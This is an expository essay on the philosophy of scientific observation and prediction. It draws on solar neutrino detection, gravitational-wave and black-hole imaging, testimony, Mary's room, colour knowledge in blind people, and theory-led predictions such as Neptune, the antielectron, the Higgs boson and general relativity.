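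The reasoning does not determine the constant κ. If κ is zero, speeds simply add, as Newton thought. If κ is 1/c², where c is the speed of light in a vacuum, the result is Einstein's theory. Both are consistent. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau measured how much of the water's speed light picks up when it travels through flowing water. The light should pick up all of the water's speed if κ is zero, and about 44 per cent if κ is 1/c². Fizeau's result was close to 44 per cent, although physicists at the time explained it differently.

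## Must observation be direct, and must it be one's own?

Fizeau saw a pattern of bright and dark bands shift sideways by less than the width of a band, and from that he calculated how much speed light picked up from the water. As with the inner core, the observation was indirect, and almost everyone who relies on it has only read about it. An old empiricist tradition would regard both facts as weaknesses. Ahmed (2025), in *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction*, describes this tradition as assuming that observation is perception, that individuals do it, and that it involves no inference.

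### Looking into the Sun

By the 1970s astrophysicists were writing that they could observe the centre of the Sun directly. They meant that they could detect neutrinos, particles with no electric charge and almost no mass, which nuclear fusion produces there in enormous numbers. Matter absorbs and scatters light from the centre so often that its energy takes many thousands of years to reach the surface, and by then it carries hardly any trace of where it started. Neutrinos pass straight through the Sun and reach the Earth about eight minutes later.

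The American philosopher Dudley Shapere defended this way of talking in *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982). On his definition, we directly observe a thing if information from it reaches a suitable receptor without interference on the way. The receptor can be an eye or a tank of liquid. But Elder (2024) explains in *On the "Direct Detection" of Gravitational Waves* that we can determine what counts as information, a suitable receptor or interference only by using existing physics. Shapere divided this background into theories of the source, the transmission and the receptor. He did not think that depending on theory made the observation suspect. In his view, scientists use existing knowledge to observe nature in new ways.

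The receptor he had in mind was about 600 tonnes of dry-cleaning fluid in the Homestake gold mine in South Dakota, nearly a mile underground. Now and then a neutrino turns an atom of chlorine-37 in the fluid into radioactive argon-37. Every couple of months the chemist Raymond Davis and his colleagues flushed the tank with helium, collected the argon and counted its decays. The rate they expected was, in simplified form,

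$$R = N\,\Phi\,P\,\sigma$$

N is the number of chlorine-37 atoms, about 2 × 10^30. Φ is the flow of neutrinos that the Sun should send through each square centimetre at the Earth, P is the fraction that arrive in a form chlorine can capture, and σ measures how readily an atom captures one. Φ comes from the theory of the source, P from that of the transmission and σ from that of the receptor. The physicist John Bahcall calculated the rate, and his later models predicted about one and a half new argon atoms a day. From 1970 to 1994, Davis found about half an atom a day.

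A single count cannot show which factor is wrong, because it depends only on their product. Davis tested the chemistry by adding small known amounts of argon to the tank and recovering more than 90 per cent. Many physicists suspected the model of the Sun, with some reason. Chlorine captures mostly energetic neutrinos, whose flow rises with roughly the 25th power of the temperature at the Sun's centre, so a centre 4 per cent cooler would send out little more than a third as many. But the observed vibrations of the Sun's surface, which depend on conditions deep inside, agreed closely with the model. Other detectors also recorded fewer neutrinos than predicted, by between half and two thirds.

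The mistake was in P, which nearly everyone had set to 1. Neutrinos come in three types, but the Sun makes only electron neutrinos, and chlorine captures only that type. Bruno Pontecorvo had suggested in 1957 that neutrinos might change into another form as they travel. In 1984 Herbert Chen realised that heavy water could test this idea. The hydrogen in heavy water has a nucleus made of a proton and a neutron. An electron neutrino can turn the neutron into a proton and release an electron, while a neutrino of any type can break the nucleus apart. Counting the first reaction gives the number of electron neutrinos, and counting the second gives the number of all neutrinos.

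The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory put 1,000 tonnes of heavy water in a Canadian nickel mine. In June 2001 its team announced that about two-thirds of solar neutrinos change type on their way to the Earth, as The Pennsylvania Gazette's *the particle sleuths* reported. In figures from the following year, the first reaction gave a flow of 1.76 million energetic neutrinos per square centimetre per second, and the second gave 5.09 million. The solar model had predicted about 5.05 million, so Bahcall's account of the Sun and Davis's neutrino count were both correct.

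This is awkward for Shapere, who used the neutrinos as his example of information that arrives without interference. Most of them had changed on the way, and the Sun's matter had helped to change the energetic ones. Under his definition, Davis may not have directly observed the Sun's centre. Toby Linden had already made a related objection in *Shapere on Observation*, that Shapere's definition is absolute while his examples are matters of probability, since neutrinos are only very unlikely to meet an obstacle. Ahmed adds that Shapere makes directness depend on our having no specific reason for doubt, and that doubt comes in degrees while the distinction between "direct" and "indirect" does not.

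But the episode also gives little support to the older view. Physicists had misread a signal from the Sun because a theory they used to interpret it was wrong, which is just what critics of indirect observation fear. Yet they corrected the error by building a second detector that was about as indirect as the first but did not depend on the faulty assumption.

### Van Fraassen's line and Hacking's microscopes

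Bas van Fraassen set out the best-known modern version of the strict view in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He holds that science aims at theories that are correct about everything observable, and that someone can accept a theory without believing its claims about what is unobservable. In a later passage quoted by Ahmed, he wrote that "observation is perception" and that perception is "possible for us without instruments". He still counts the moons of Jupiter as observable, because an astronaut close enough could see them with the naked eye, but not electrons, which nobody could see from anywhere.

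One common complaint is that van Fraassen's line between the observable and the unobservable is arbitrary. *Technology-Mediated Observation* points out that many people cannot observe their surroundings well without glasses. There is no obvious place to stop between glasses, a magnifying glass and a microscope. Van Fraassen can rightly answer that a vague distinction may still be a real one. Paul Churchland's objection is harder to answer. We have never visited a planet in a distant galaxy, so our beliefs about it go beyond what anyone has perceived, just as our beliefs about electrons do. It is unclear why it should matter that the obstacle is distance in one case and size in the other. Where van Fraassen draws the line also does not depend on how good the evidence is. He could arguably call the Earth's inner core observable because it is a very large lump of metal, although nobody will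 ever look at it. Biologists photograph viruses every day, yet a virus is unobservable by his standard.

Ian Hacking challenged the line in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Biologists using an electron microscope had seen small dense bodies in blood platelets and wondered whether the instrument had created them. They placed a specimen on a tiny grid of squares labelled with letters and examined it under a fluorescence microscope, which works on quite different physical principles. The bodies appeared in the same squares and in the same arrangement. Hacking thought it would be a preposterous coincidence if two unrelated processes produced the same illusion. His second argument concerned the grids themselves. Technicians draw a grid large enough to see, shrink it photographically and print it in metal. The microscope then shows a grid with the same letters, so its image of something too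 small to see with the naked eye is evidently accurate.

Van Fraassen replied that Hacking assumes what he needs to prove, because we know that the tiny grid has this pattern only if we already trust the theory of the shrinking process. Van Fraassen is right, so Hacking has not refuted him. But anyone who rejects the grid for this reason has to suppose that the shrinking process fails and that the microscope also fails in exactly the way that hides the first failure. Agreement between independent methods is strong evidence, though not proof, for the same reason that Sudbury's result was convincing.

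Hacking also thought that scientists are most entitled to believe in things they can manipulate, such as the electrons they spray onto a target to change its charge. This made him sceptical about astronomy. *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2025) quotes him as saying that astronomy's method has not changed since ancient times and that the field "is not a natural science at all".

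James Bogen and James Woodward made the dispute about the word "observe" look less important in *Saving the Phenomena* (1988) by separating data from phenomena. Data are records, such as the readings a chemist takes while melting samples of lead. The readings scatter because thermometers and samples are imperfect, and possibly none of them is exactly right. The melting point of lead is a phenomenon, a stable feature of the world for which the readings are evidence. Theories of metals explain the melting point, but not why the third reading was a little high, which a draught may have caused.

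If Bogen and Woodward are right, scientists perceive data and usually infer phenomena, even in cases as ordinary as this one. We need to know whether a record is reliable evidence for the phenomenon. Davis's decay counts were reliable evidence for the number of electron neutrinos reaching his tank, but not for the number leaving the Sun until somebody knew P.

### Gravitational waves and the black-hole images

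In September 2015 the two observatories of LIGO, in Washington State and Louisiana, recorded a gravitational wave, a ripple in the geometry of space that general relativity predicts. Each observatory compares the lengths of two perpendicular arms by means of laser light. A wave of strain h changes the difference between them by

$$\Delta L = hL$$

where L is the length of an arm, 4 kilometres. With h around 10^-21, the change is about 4 × 10^-18 metres, hundreds of times smaller than a proton.

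Noise easily produces changes of that size, so the team needed to know how often noise alone would produce matching signals at both sites. Because they could not switch off gravitational waves, Elder explains, they repeatedly shifted one site's record by a tenth of a second against the other's. A real wave crosses both sites within about a hundredth of a second, so any match in the shifted records had to be a coincidence. Repeating the shifts turned 16 days of data into the equivalent of about 608,000 years of noise. The team estimated that chance would produce a signal as strong as theirs less than once in 203,000 years.

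The LIGO collaboration announced a "direct detection" of gravitational waves. The word "direct" annoyed some physicists because there was already good evidence for the waves. Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor had discovered a pair of neutron stars in 1974, one of which sends out regular radio pulses. The timing of the pulses later showed that the stars were spiralling together at the rate expected if they were losing energy to gravitational waves. Taylor objected that LIGO had also inferred a wave, using electronics and long calculations, rather than measuring its mirrors with a ruler. The collaboration's members voted to keep "direct" out of their paper's title but allow it in the text.

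Elder thinks there was a real difference, but not in the number of inferences. If something had blocked the gravitational waves before they reached Earth, LIGO's evidence would have disappeared, while Taylor's would have been the same as long as the radio pulses got through. LIGO's raw reading measures the strain of the wave itself, so trusting the detection mainly means trusting the detector. Taylor's raw readings are arrival times of radio pulses, and inferring gravitational waves from them also requires a model of two distant stars.

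One could treat the neutron stars as part of Taylor's detector. Elder answers that scientists can test LIGO by pushing its mirrors with lasers and planting fake signals to see whether the analysis finds them, but they can't do this to a neutron star. Relying on such tests is a problem because people also use instruments they didn't build. Ahmed challenges Shapere's account with a plan to photograph planets of other stars by using the Sun's gravity as a lens, with a telescope 650 to 800 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. If the Sun is part of the detector, the detector includes something nobody can adjust. If it isn't, the method is indirect, although its proponents call it direct imaging.

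Whether a detection is direct in Elder's sense affects where we should look for mistakes, but she does not claim that direct detections are better. An indirect detection based on a well-understood pair of stars can be more trustworthy than a direct one from a badly understood machine. Around 1970, for example, Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. His method would have been direct by Elder's standard, but other physicists could not reproduce his results and concluded that his bars were not sensitive enough.

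By the same standard, LIGO's observation of two merging black holes was indirect, despite the announcement, because the masses and spins come from matching the wave to models of the source. Doboszewski and Elder ask whether this makes the argument circular. Their example is using a mercury thermometer to test whether substances expand when heated, which works only if mercury expands when heated. Checking the thermometer against one of another kind avoids the circularity. LIGO had a comparable check on the wave. One search compared the data with some 250,000 signals predicted by general relativity, and another looked for bursts of energy at both sites without assuming their shape. Both found the signal.

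Physicists had no such check on the black holes, because only the wave reached us from them. They can still test general relativity by adding adjustable terms to the predicted signals. These terms would be zero if the theory is correct, so physicists check whether other values fit the data better. They have also looked for echoes that an object with a surface might produce, so far without success. These tests cannot exclude every alternative, but they show that the data could have been inconsistent with the theory.

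The first image of a black hole's surroundings, which the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration released in 2019, mixes the two kinds of inference. Radio dishes around the world recorded waves from the centre of the galaxy M87. Each pair of dishes measures one component of the brightness pattern, so the full set leaves gaps that many different pictures could fill. The team used three imaging methods that assumed little about the source, and all three gave a lopsided bright ring around a dark centre. Doboszewski and Elder (2024), in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, argue that the image can be trusted because the methods agree. This agreement does not justify trusting every detail. Radio waves have no colour, for example, and Ochigame, Skulberg and van Dongen (2026), in *Coloring Black Holes*, find that there were "countless plausible ways" to render the result.

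The team estimated the black hole's mass, about 6.5 billion times the Sun's, in three ways, but Doboszewski and Elder point out that all three used the same library of simulations based on general relativity. An error in the library would have affected all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. However, other astronomers had already estimated the mass from the motions of stars and gas near the centre of the galaxy. The image agreed with the estimate from stars, about 6.2 billion, rather than the one from gas, about 3.5 billion.

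None of these cases gives a reason to demand direct observation for its own sake. A long chain of inference can fail in more places than a short one, but it may still be safer if scientists can check each step or compare the conclusion with one reached another way.

### Taking other people's word

More than a thousand people signed the paper that announced LIGO's detection of a gravitational wave, and none of them could have checked all of it. A specialist in mirrors, for example, trusts the specialists in statistics. Philosophers call this source of belief testimony, meaning anything people tell one another in speech or writing.

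David Hume argued in 1748 that we should believe testimony only because experience has taught us that reports of that kind tend to be true. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. He argued that a child who did not start by trusting others would never learn enough to check what they say. Reid seems right about how people begin. The difference matters less for scientific claims, because adults usually have evidence about which sources are reliable. Neither view requires people to have made an observation themselves in order to believe it.

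Bayes' rule treats a witness in much the same way as an instrument. Suppose a technician reports a signal 95 per cent of the time when there is one and 5 per cent of the time when there isn't. Her report multiplies the odds that there was a signal by 0.95/0.05 = 19, which is a little over 4 bits. If a colleague who is equally error-prone passes her report on, the factor drops to

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05}{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 9.5$$

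The extra link removes about one bit of evidence. But if the colleague watched a separate instrument, and his errors are independent of hers, the two reports together multiply the odds by 19 × 19 = 361. Second-hand knowledge can therefore be much better than first-hand knowledge, since one person can collect the reports of many. Second-hand knowledge is less reliable when the reports share a hidden source, as the three estimates of the black hole's mass partly did.

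Testimony depends on someone having observed something, but the people who then pass it on don't have to believe it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because it is her job, and her pupils can learn it from her. Language models, which learn largely from what people have written, are an extreme case of this dependence on others.

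### Mary's room

Some things may be impossible to learn at second hand. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson gave the most famous example in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and a black-and-white screen. She knows all the physics and physiology of colour and colour vision. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson argued as follows.

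1. Before she left, Mary knew all the physical facts about colour vision.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. So there are facts about colour vision that are not physical facts.

He was arguing against physicalism, the view that all facts are physical. Physicalists have mostly accepted that something happens to Mary but denied that she learns a new fact.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that Mary gains abilities. She can now recognise red by sight, imagine it and remember it, and nobody acquires such skills just by reading, as nobody learns to ride a bicycle that way. Jackson's defenders answer that she also seems to discover that other people have been having experiences like this one all along. Earl Conee proposed that she becomes acquainted with red, much as someone who already knows every fact about Paris gets to know the city by going there, without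 necessarily learning another fact. Brian Loar and others think that she learns an old fact in a new guise. Someone may know that a glass contains water without knowing that it contains H₂O, although this is the same fact. Similarly, on this view, Mary acquires a new concept for a brain state she had already described in scientific terms.

These replies disagree about what experience is, but they have the same consequence for physics. If Lewis and Nemirow are right, Mary lacked certain skills, and she could have used a spectrometer to sort tomatoes. If Conee is right, she lacked a meeting with red, and if Loar is right, a way of thinking about facts she already had. Even on Jackson's original view she lacked only facts about experience. At the time he also believed that these features of experience have no effects on the physical world, in which case no physical prediction could depend on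 what she was missing. (He later gave up the argument and became a physicalist.)

The case of Mary does not prove that physics needs no personal observation, because Jackson stipulates that she knows all the physics. Still, the stipulation is not far-fetched. The Norwegian vision scientist Knut Nordby, who was born unable to see any colour, knew the physics and physiology of colour thoroughly. He wrote that this had not taught him what colours are like.

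The science of colour did need somebody who could see colours. A pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light look the same to most people, although a spectrometer can tell them apart. James Clerk Maxwell studied such matches in the 1850s by having people adjust coloured lights or papers until they could see no difference. Mary or Nordby could read and use his results, but he could not have obtained them if nobody had ever seen colours.

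### What people born blind know about appearances

John Locke wrote in 1690 of a blind man who, after much thought, said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke took this to show that words cannot convey an idea to someone who lacks the sense for it. Psychologists have since questioned blind people more systematically.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults*, compared 20 adults blind from birth with two sighted groups, of 20 and 35. Participants ordered animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, picked the animal with the odd shape from a set, and chose the texture that fitted an animal. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* mentions, as a typical difference, that both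 groups judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears larger than cows.

Kim and colleagues found that colour was the easiest feature for sighted people to put into words, yet it was also where blind and sighted participants disagreed most. This is surprising, because one would expect blind people to learn appearances from sighted people's descriptions. The pattern of answers suggested that blind participants had worked out much of what they knew from the kind of animal and where it lives. If bats are mammals, they probably have fur, and if they fly, they are probably shaped something like birds. Such inferences work well for texture and shape but badly for colour, which varies a great deal among closely related animals.

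Touch may explain part of the agreement about shape and size. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls these properties "remappable" because other senses can supply the information that sight usually does. Most people have never felt a rhino, but they have felt other animals and perhaps a toy rhino. Colour is the better test because no sense other than sight detects it.

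In 2021 Kim, Bedny and two colleagues published such a test, *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults*. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but the two groups reasoned in much the same way about whether two things of the same kind would have the same colour. Both thought that two bananas or two stop signs would probably match and that two cars might well differ. They also applied this reasoning to invented objects, and gave similar explanations: a banana's colour comes from its nature, a stop sign's colour serves a purpose, and a car's colour is a matter of taste.

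Other studies find that the gap is widest in the details of living things. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people differ more about how similar a crow is to a dove than about how similar a swamp is to a bay. In a preregistered study, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind participants listed fewer perceptual features for animals than sighted participants, though the two groups shared much of their knowledge.

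These studies measure what people happen to have learned, not what they could learn, and anyone can learn the colour of a polar bear from a short sentence. They are strong evidence against Locke's suggestion that blind people can have only empty words for colour. They also suggest that second-hand knowledge is strongest where a learner can infer facts nobody has mentioned from those already known. A bear's colour cannot be inferred from its being a bear, so someone who has neither seen it nor heard about it can only guess.

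## How far can theory run ahead of observation?

People born blind can infer the texture of an animal they have never touched from what they know about other animals. Physicists have similarly predicted planets and particles that nobody had knowingly observed, and people often cite these successes as proof that theory can get far ahead of observation. How far ahead it got depends on what information went into each prediction and what the theory left open.

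### Neptune, the antielectron and the Higgs boson

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its predicted path by more than 50 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), even after astronomers allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes several explanations they considered, including errors in old records, a collision with a comet, a large moon, and a law of gravity that changes far from the Sun. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier trusted Newton's law and tried to calculate the orbit of an unseen planet from the deviations.

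The deviations alone could not tell him the planet's distance, because a heavy planet far away pulls about as hard as a light one nearby. He therefore started from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the distances of the known planets,

$$a = 0.4 + 0.3 \times 2^n$$

where a is the distance from the Sun in units of the Earth's distance. The rule gives 19.6 for Uranus (n = 6), which is nearly right, and 38.8 for the next planet. Nobody had a theory that explained the rule.

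Le Verrier predicted that Neptune would be at a longitude of 325°58′. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and the student Heinrich d'Arrest searched that part of the sky from Berlin and soon found an object that was missing from a new star chart. It was at 326°57′, about one degree from the predicted position. But Le Verrier's orbit was badly wrong in other ways, according to the figures Krajnović collects.

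| | Le Verrier's planet | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | 36.15 | 30.11 |
| Period in years | 217.4 | 164.8 |
| Eccentricity (0 = circle) | 0.108 | 0.009 |
| Mass (Sun = 1) | 0.00011 | 0.00005 |

The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called Neptune's discovery a "happy accident". Krajnović argues convincingly that it was not. Neptune had disturbed Uranus most strongly in the preceding decades, so any orbit that fitted the deviations had to run close to the real one during those years. The data therefore fixed the planet's direction well but the rest of its orbit poorly. Newton's laws could not supply the data or determine how many planets there are. Looking was not enough either, since James Challis, searching from Cambridge, recorded Neptune twice that August without recognising it.

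The British physicist Paul Dirac had less to go on when he predicted the antielectron. In 1928 he combined quantum mechanics with special relativity in an equation for the electron, whose mass and charge physicists had already measured. In relativity, the energy E of a particle with mass m and momentum p satisfies

$$E^2 = p^2c^2 + m^2c^4$$

so E can be positive or negative. Earlier physicists had simply ignored the negative solutions. In quantum mechanics an electron can jump from one energy to another, so every electron ought to fall into a state of negative energy. Dirac suggested that electrons already fill almost all of those states. Two electrons cannot share a state, so the others have nowhere to fall. An empty state, or hole, would behave like a particle with positive charge.

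Dirac first took the holes to be protons, the only positive particles then known. Other physicists pointed out that a hole must have the same mass as an electron, while a proton is about 1,836 times heavier. They also noted that if holes were protons, electrons would fall into them and ordinary atoms would vanish. In 1931 Dirac concluded that the hole was a new particle. The next year Carl Anderson, who was photographing cosmic ray tracks in California and not looking for Dirac's particle, found a track that bent in a magnetic field as a positive particle's would but ran much further than a proton's could. Dirac's theory had predicted the particle's charge and mass from those of the electron, but it could not have predicted the electron's own mass or that electrons exist. Physicists have since dropped the picture of a filled sea of electrons, so the correct prediction did not show that every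 assumption behind it was correct.

The theory behind the Higgs boson left a larger gap. In 1964 Peter Higgs and several others proposed that a field throughout space gives some particles their mass. In the simplest version, the field's own particle has mass

$$m_H = v\sqrt{2\lambda}$$

Here v measures the strength of the field in empty space. Physicists had calculated from the lifetime of another particle, the muon, that v is about 246 GeV (1 GeV is slightly more than the mass of a proton). But the theory doesn't fix λ, which measures how strongly the field interacts with itself. Theorists could argue that the Higgs particle, or something else that played the same role, had to appear below roughly 1,000 GeV, because otherwise the calculated probabilities of some collisions would exceed one. In July 2012 two teams at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, announced a particle of about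 125 GeV. Physicists needed that measurement to learn that λ is about 0.13.

### General relativity before the eclipse

Einstein's theory of gravity, often described as a triumph of pure thought, is the most impressive case. Its three main inputs were the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, which experimenters had tested to about one part in a billion; the constant speed of light, from special relativity; and the requirement that the new theory agree with Newton's wherever gravity is weak and bodies move slowly.

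In 1907 Einstein noticed that gravity resembles acceleration. In a closed box that accelerates upwards through empty space, gold and copper "fall" to the floor together, just as they do on the Earth. He supposed that the two situations are alike for light as well. A ray that crosses the accelerating box seems to curve downwards, because the floor is speeding up towards it, so gravity should bend light too. In 1911 he calculated how much a ray bends as it grazes the Sun:

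$$\theta_{1911} = \frac{2GM}{c^2R} \approx 0.87 \text{ arcseconds}$$

where M is the Sun's mass and R its radius. Astronomers can look for this only during a total eclipse, when stars near the Sun become visible. Rain spoiled an attempt in Brazil in 1912, and the outbreak of war stopped a German expedition to the Crimea in 1914. This was lucky for Einstein, because his figure was wrong.

He had meanwhile turned to the mathematics of curved spaces with his friend Marcel Grossmann. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes how they came very close to the right equations in 1912 and 1913. They rejected them because they mistakenly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity, and published worse ones.

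The planet Mercury helped to expose the mistake. Its orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, and the pull of the other planets explained all of the turning except about 43 arcseconds a century. The equations of 1913 gave only 18. In November 1915 Einstein went back to his earlier approach, and on the 18th he announced that his revised equations turn the ellipse on each orbit by an additional

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2 a(1-e^2)}$$

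where a is half the length of the ellipse and e its eccentricity. For Mercury this is about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. Astronomers had already measured every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. The final equations followed a week later.

The new theory also doubled the bending of light:

$$\theta_{1915} = \frac{4GM}{c^2R} \approx 1.75 \text{ arcseconds}$$

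In effect, the 1911 calculation included gravity's influence on time but left out the curvature of space, which contributes an equal amount.

Zahavy stresses that when Einstein developed general relativity, Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly and nobody needed a new theory to fit the data. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) emphasises that Einstein tested his ideas against Mercury as he went along, and that rival theories were in circulation. Both are right. Einstein used few observations, though many more than the few frames of video from which, on one bold claim, an ideal reasoner might guess at relativity. Without them, he would have had trouble choosing between theories. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had published a theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity, made all bodies fall alike and agreed with Newton's theory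 for weak gravity. It was simpler than Einstein's and just as consistent, but it predicted that Mercury's orbit would turn slightly the wrong way and that gravity would not bend light.

British astronomers measured the bending during the eclipse of 29 May 1919, from Sobral in Brazil and the island of Príncipe off West Africa. They compared photographs of stars near the eclipsed Sun with photographs of the same stars taken at night. One telescope at Sobral gave 1.98 arcseconds, and the Príncipe plates gave 1.61. A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to the 1911 value, but the team set that result aside because the images were blurred. Some later critics suspected bias, because Arthur Eddington, who led the Príncipe party, already believed the theory. But the decision looks sound in retrospect. In 1979 astronomers measured the blurred plates again with modern equipment and got about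 1.55. Radio telescopes have since confirmed Einstein's final value to better than one part in a thousand.

### Can a known fact confirm a theory?

Before the eclipse, the main evidence for general relativity was an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. How strongly it supported the theory depends on the competing explanations. In 1906 the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger had proposed that dust near the Sun pulls on Mercury, and he could choose the amount of dust to fit the observations. Suppose, for illustration, that the dust could equally well have made the orbit advance by any amount from 0 to 100 arcseconds a century, and that astronomers knew the true figure to within 1 arcsecond. The observed value then had a probability of about 2 per cent under the dust hypothesis and close to 100 per cent under Einstein's theory. The likelihood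 ratio is about 50, or between 5 and 6 bits. This is strong evidence, but a physicist who had put the odds against so strange a theory at 1,000 to 1 would still have put them at 20 to 1 afterwards.

The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayes' rule seems to give a quite different answer. For a single theory H and evidence e, the rule becomes

$$P(H \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(e)}$$

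If physicists already know e, they give it a probability of 1, whether or not they assume H. The right-hand side is then just P(H), so e cannot change their confidence in H. But Einstein and many others thought that Mercury's orbit supported the theory. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that physicists did learn in November 1915 that the theory implies 43 arcseconds. An ideal reasoner would have seen this as soon as the theory existed, but people have to work it out. Other philosophers recommend asking how probable the evidence would have been for someone who did not yet know it, as in the calculation with the dust. It is hard to say what else such a person would have believed. Still, this second reply seems better, because Mercury's orbit continues to support the theory long after everyone has learned of the derivation.

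Philosophers also dispute whether a successful prediction is stronger evidence than an equally good fit to known data. The usual argument for prediction is that a theorist who knows the answer can build a theory to match it, as Eddington did when he moved from 136 to 137. Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that what matters is whether the theorist used the fact to construct the theory, regardless of when the fact became known. Einstein did not put the 43 arcseconds into his equations, but he discarded an earlier set partly because it failed to account for Mercury's orbit. If we double the chance of an accidental match to allow for his two attempts, the likelihood ratio falls from 50 to 25, a loss of one bit of evidence. A theorist who had tried hundreds of equations would have deserved almost no credit for the match. The eclipse was a valuable test because nobody could have tailored the theory to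 a result that did not exist yet.

### Predictions that failed

In 1859, Le Verrier tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way he had explained that of Uranus. He trusted Newton's law and inferred that a planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, circled the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. That year an amateur astronomer reported seeing the planet, which the press named Vulcan, but nobody ever found it again. Le Verrier's calculation was competent, and the same method had recently led to the discovery of Neptune, but explaining Mercury's orbit required a change to the law of gravity.

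Pluto was found near a predicted position by coincidence. The American astronomer Percival Lowell had inferred another planet from small remaining deviations in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto about six degrees from one of Lowell's predicted positions. In 1978 the discovery of a moon orbiting Pluto let astronomers calculate Pluto's mass, which was far too small to have caused those deviations.

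In particle physics, Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow published the simplest grand unified theory in 1974. It treats three of the four known forces as aspects of one, and elegantly explains why the charges of the proton and the electron cancel exactly. It also implies that protons decay, with an average lifetime of at most about 10^31 years. Experimenters can test this without waiting that long by watching enough protons. One team searched 3,300 tonnes of water inside a detector in an Ohio salt mine. That water contained about 10^33 protons, so about a hundred should have decayed each year. In 1983 the team reported no decays of the main expected kind in 80 days of observation. A larger detector in Japan has since raised the minimum lifetime for that kind of decay to more than 10^34 years. More complicated unified theories remain possible because they predict longer proton lifetimes.

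Many physicists also expected the LHC to find supersymmetric particles, heavier partners of the known ones. Quantum effects should push the Higgs mass up towards the highest energies in physics, unless enormous contributions cancel to about 30 decimal places. Partner particles would cancel these contributions automatically, provided the partners were not much heavier than about 1,000 GeV. The LHC has found none, and in the simplest models it has ruled out some types with masses up to about 2,000 GeV.

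This does not refute supersymmetry, because the theory does not fix the masses of the partners. The failed premise was "naturalness", the idea that a theory should not depend on delicate cancellations. Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, argues that numerical measures of fine-tuning depend on which quantities a physicist treats as fundamental and on the prior probabilities assigned to their values. He allows that for the Higgs the expectation rested on more than taste, since large-scale physics usually doesn't depend on the details of much smaller scales. But this reasoning, which had worked well elsewhere, still gave the wrong answer. Profumo also mentions a larger error in a standard estimate of the energy of empty space, which exceeds the observed value by about 120 orders of magnitude.

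A list of successes misleads because it leaves out failures like these. Suppose theorists make 100 bold predictions and 10 come true. If popular histories describe all 10 successes and only two of the failures, a reader will think such predictions succeed five times in six, when the true rate is one in ten. To learn how far to trust theory ahead of the evidence, we would need a record of all the predictions that competent theorists made with similar confidence, and nobody has compiled one.

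### The no-alternatives argument

A theory may go untested for decades because no one can carry out the necessary experiments. String theory is the main example. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) ask in *The No Alternatives Argument* whether physicists can still have evidence for such a theory.

1. Scientists have tried hard to find a rival to a theory H that meets the same theoretical requirements and fits the same data, and they have failed.
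2. Failure is more likely if few rivals exist than if many do, so it raises the probability that few exist.
3. The fewer rivals there are, the more likely it is that H, the one scientists happened to find, agrees with all past and future observations.
4. So the failure raises the probability that H agrees with all past and future observations.

Dawid and colleagues prove that this follows under fairly weak assumptions. One is that the difficulty of the problem does not depend on the number of rivals. Another is that failure to find a rival bears on H only through what it indicates about that number. They count two theories as one if they make the same predictions or differ only in the value of a constant. Their example is the Higgs mechanism, which physicists trusted for decades because nobody could find another that worked, although they had little confidence in any particular version of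 it. Because versions that differ only in a constant count as one theory, an argument of this kind could not have established the Higgs boson's mass.

The size of the effect depends on how hard rivals are to find, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are either no rivals or ten, with equal probability. H has an 80 per cent chance of being right if there are none and a 10 per cent chance if there are ten, so its overall probability is 45 per cent. If scientists would have a 50 per cent chance of missing all ten, their failure to find any raises the probability that there are none to two thirds, and the probability of H to about 57 per cent. If the problem is so hard that they would have a 95 per cent chance of missing all ten, the same failure raises the probability of H only to about 46 per cent.

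Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Failing to find a rival is also evidence that the problem is too difficult for present-day science, and may support that conclusion more strongly than it supports H. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) calls alternatives that nobody has thought of "the obvious vulnerability" of the argument. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that science is full of such alternatives, and Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, agrees that the problem reveals something deep about science. In the case of Vulcan, astronomers in 1859 still had no rival to Newton's law that fitted the planets as well, after more than 150 years, and nobody had thought of the right one.

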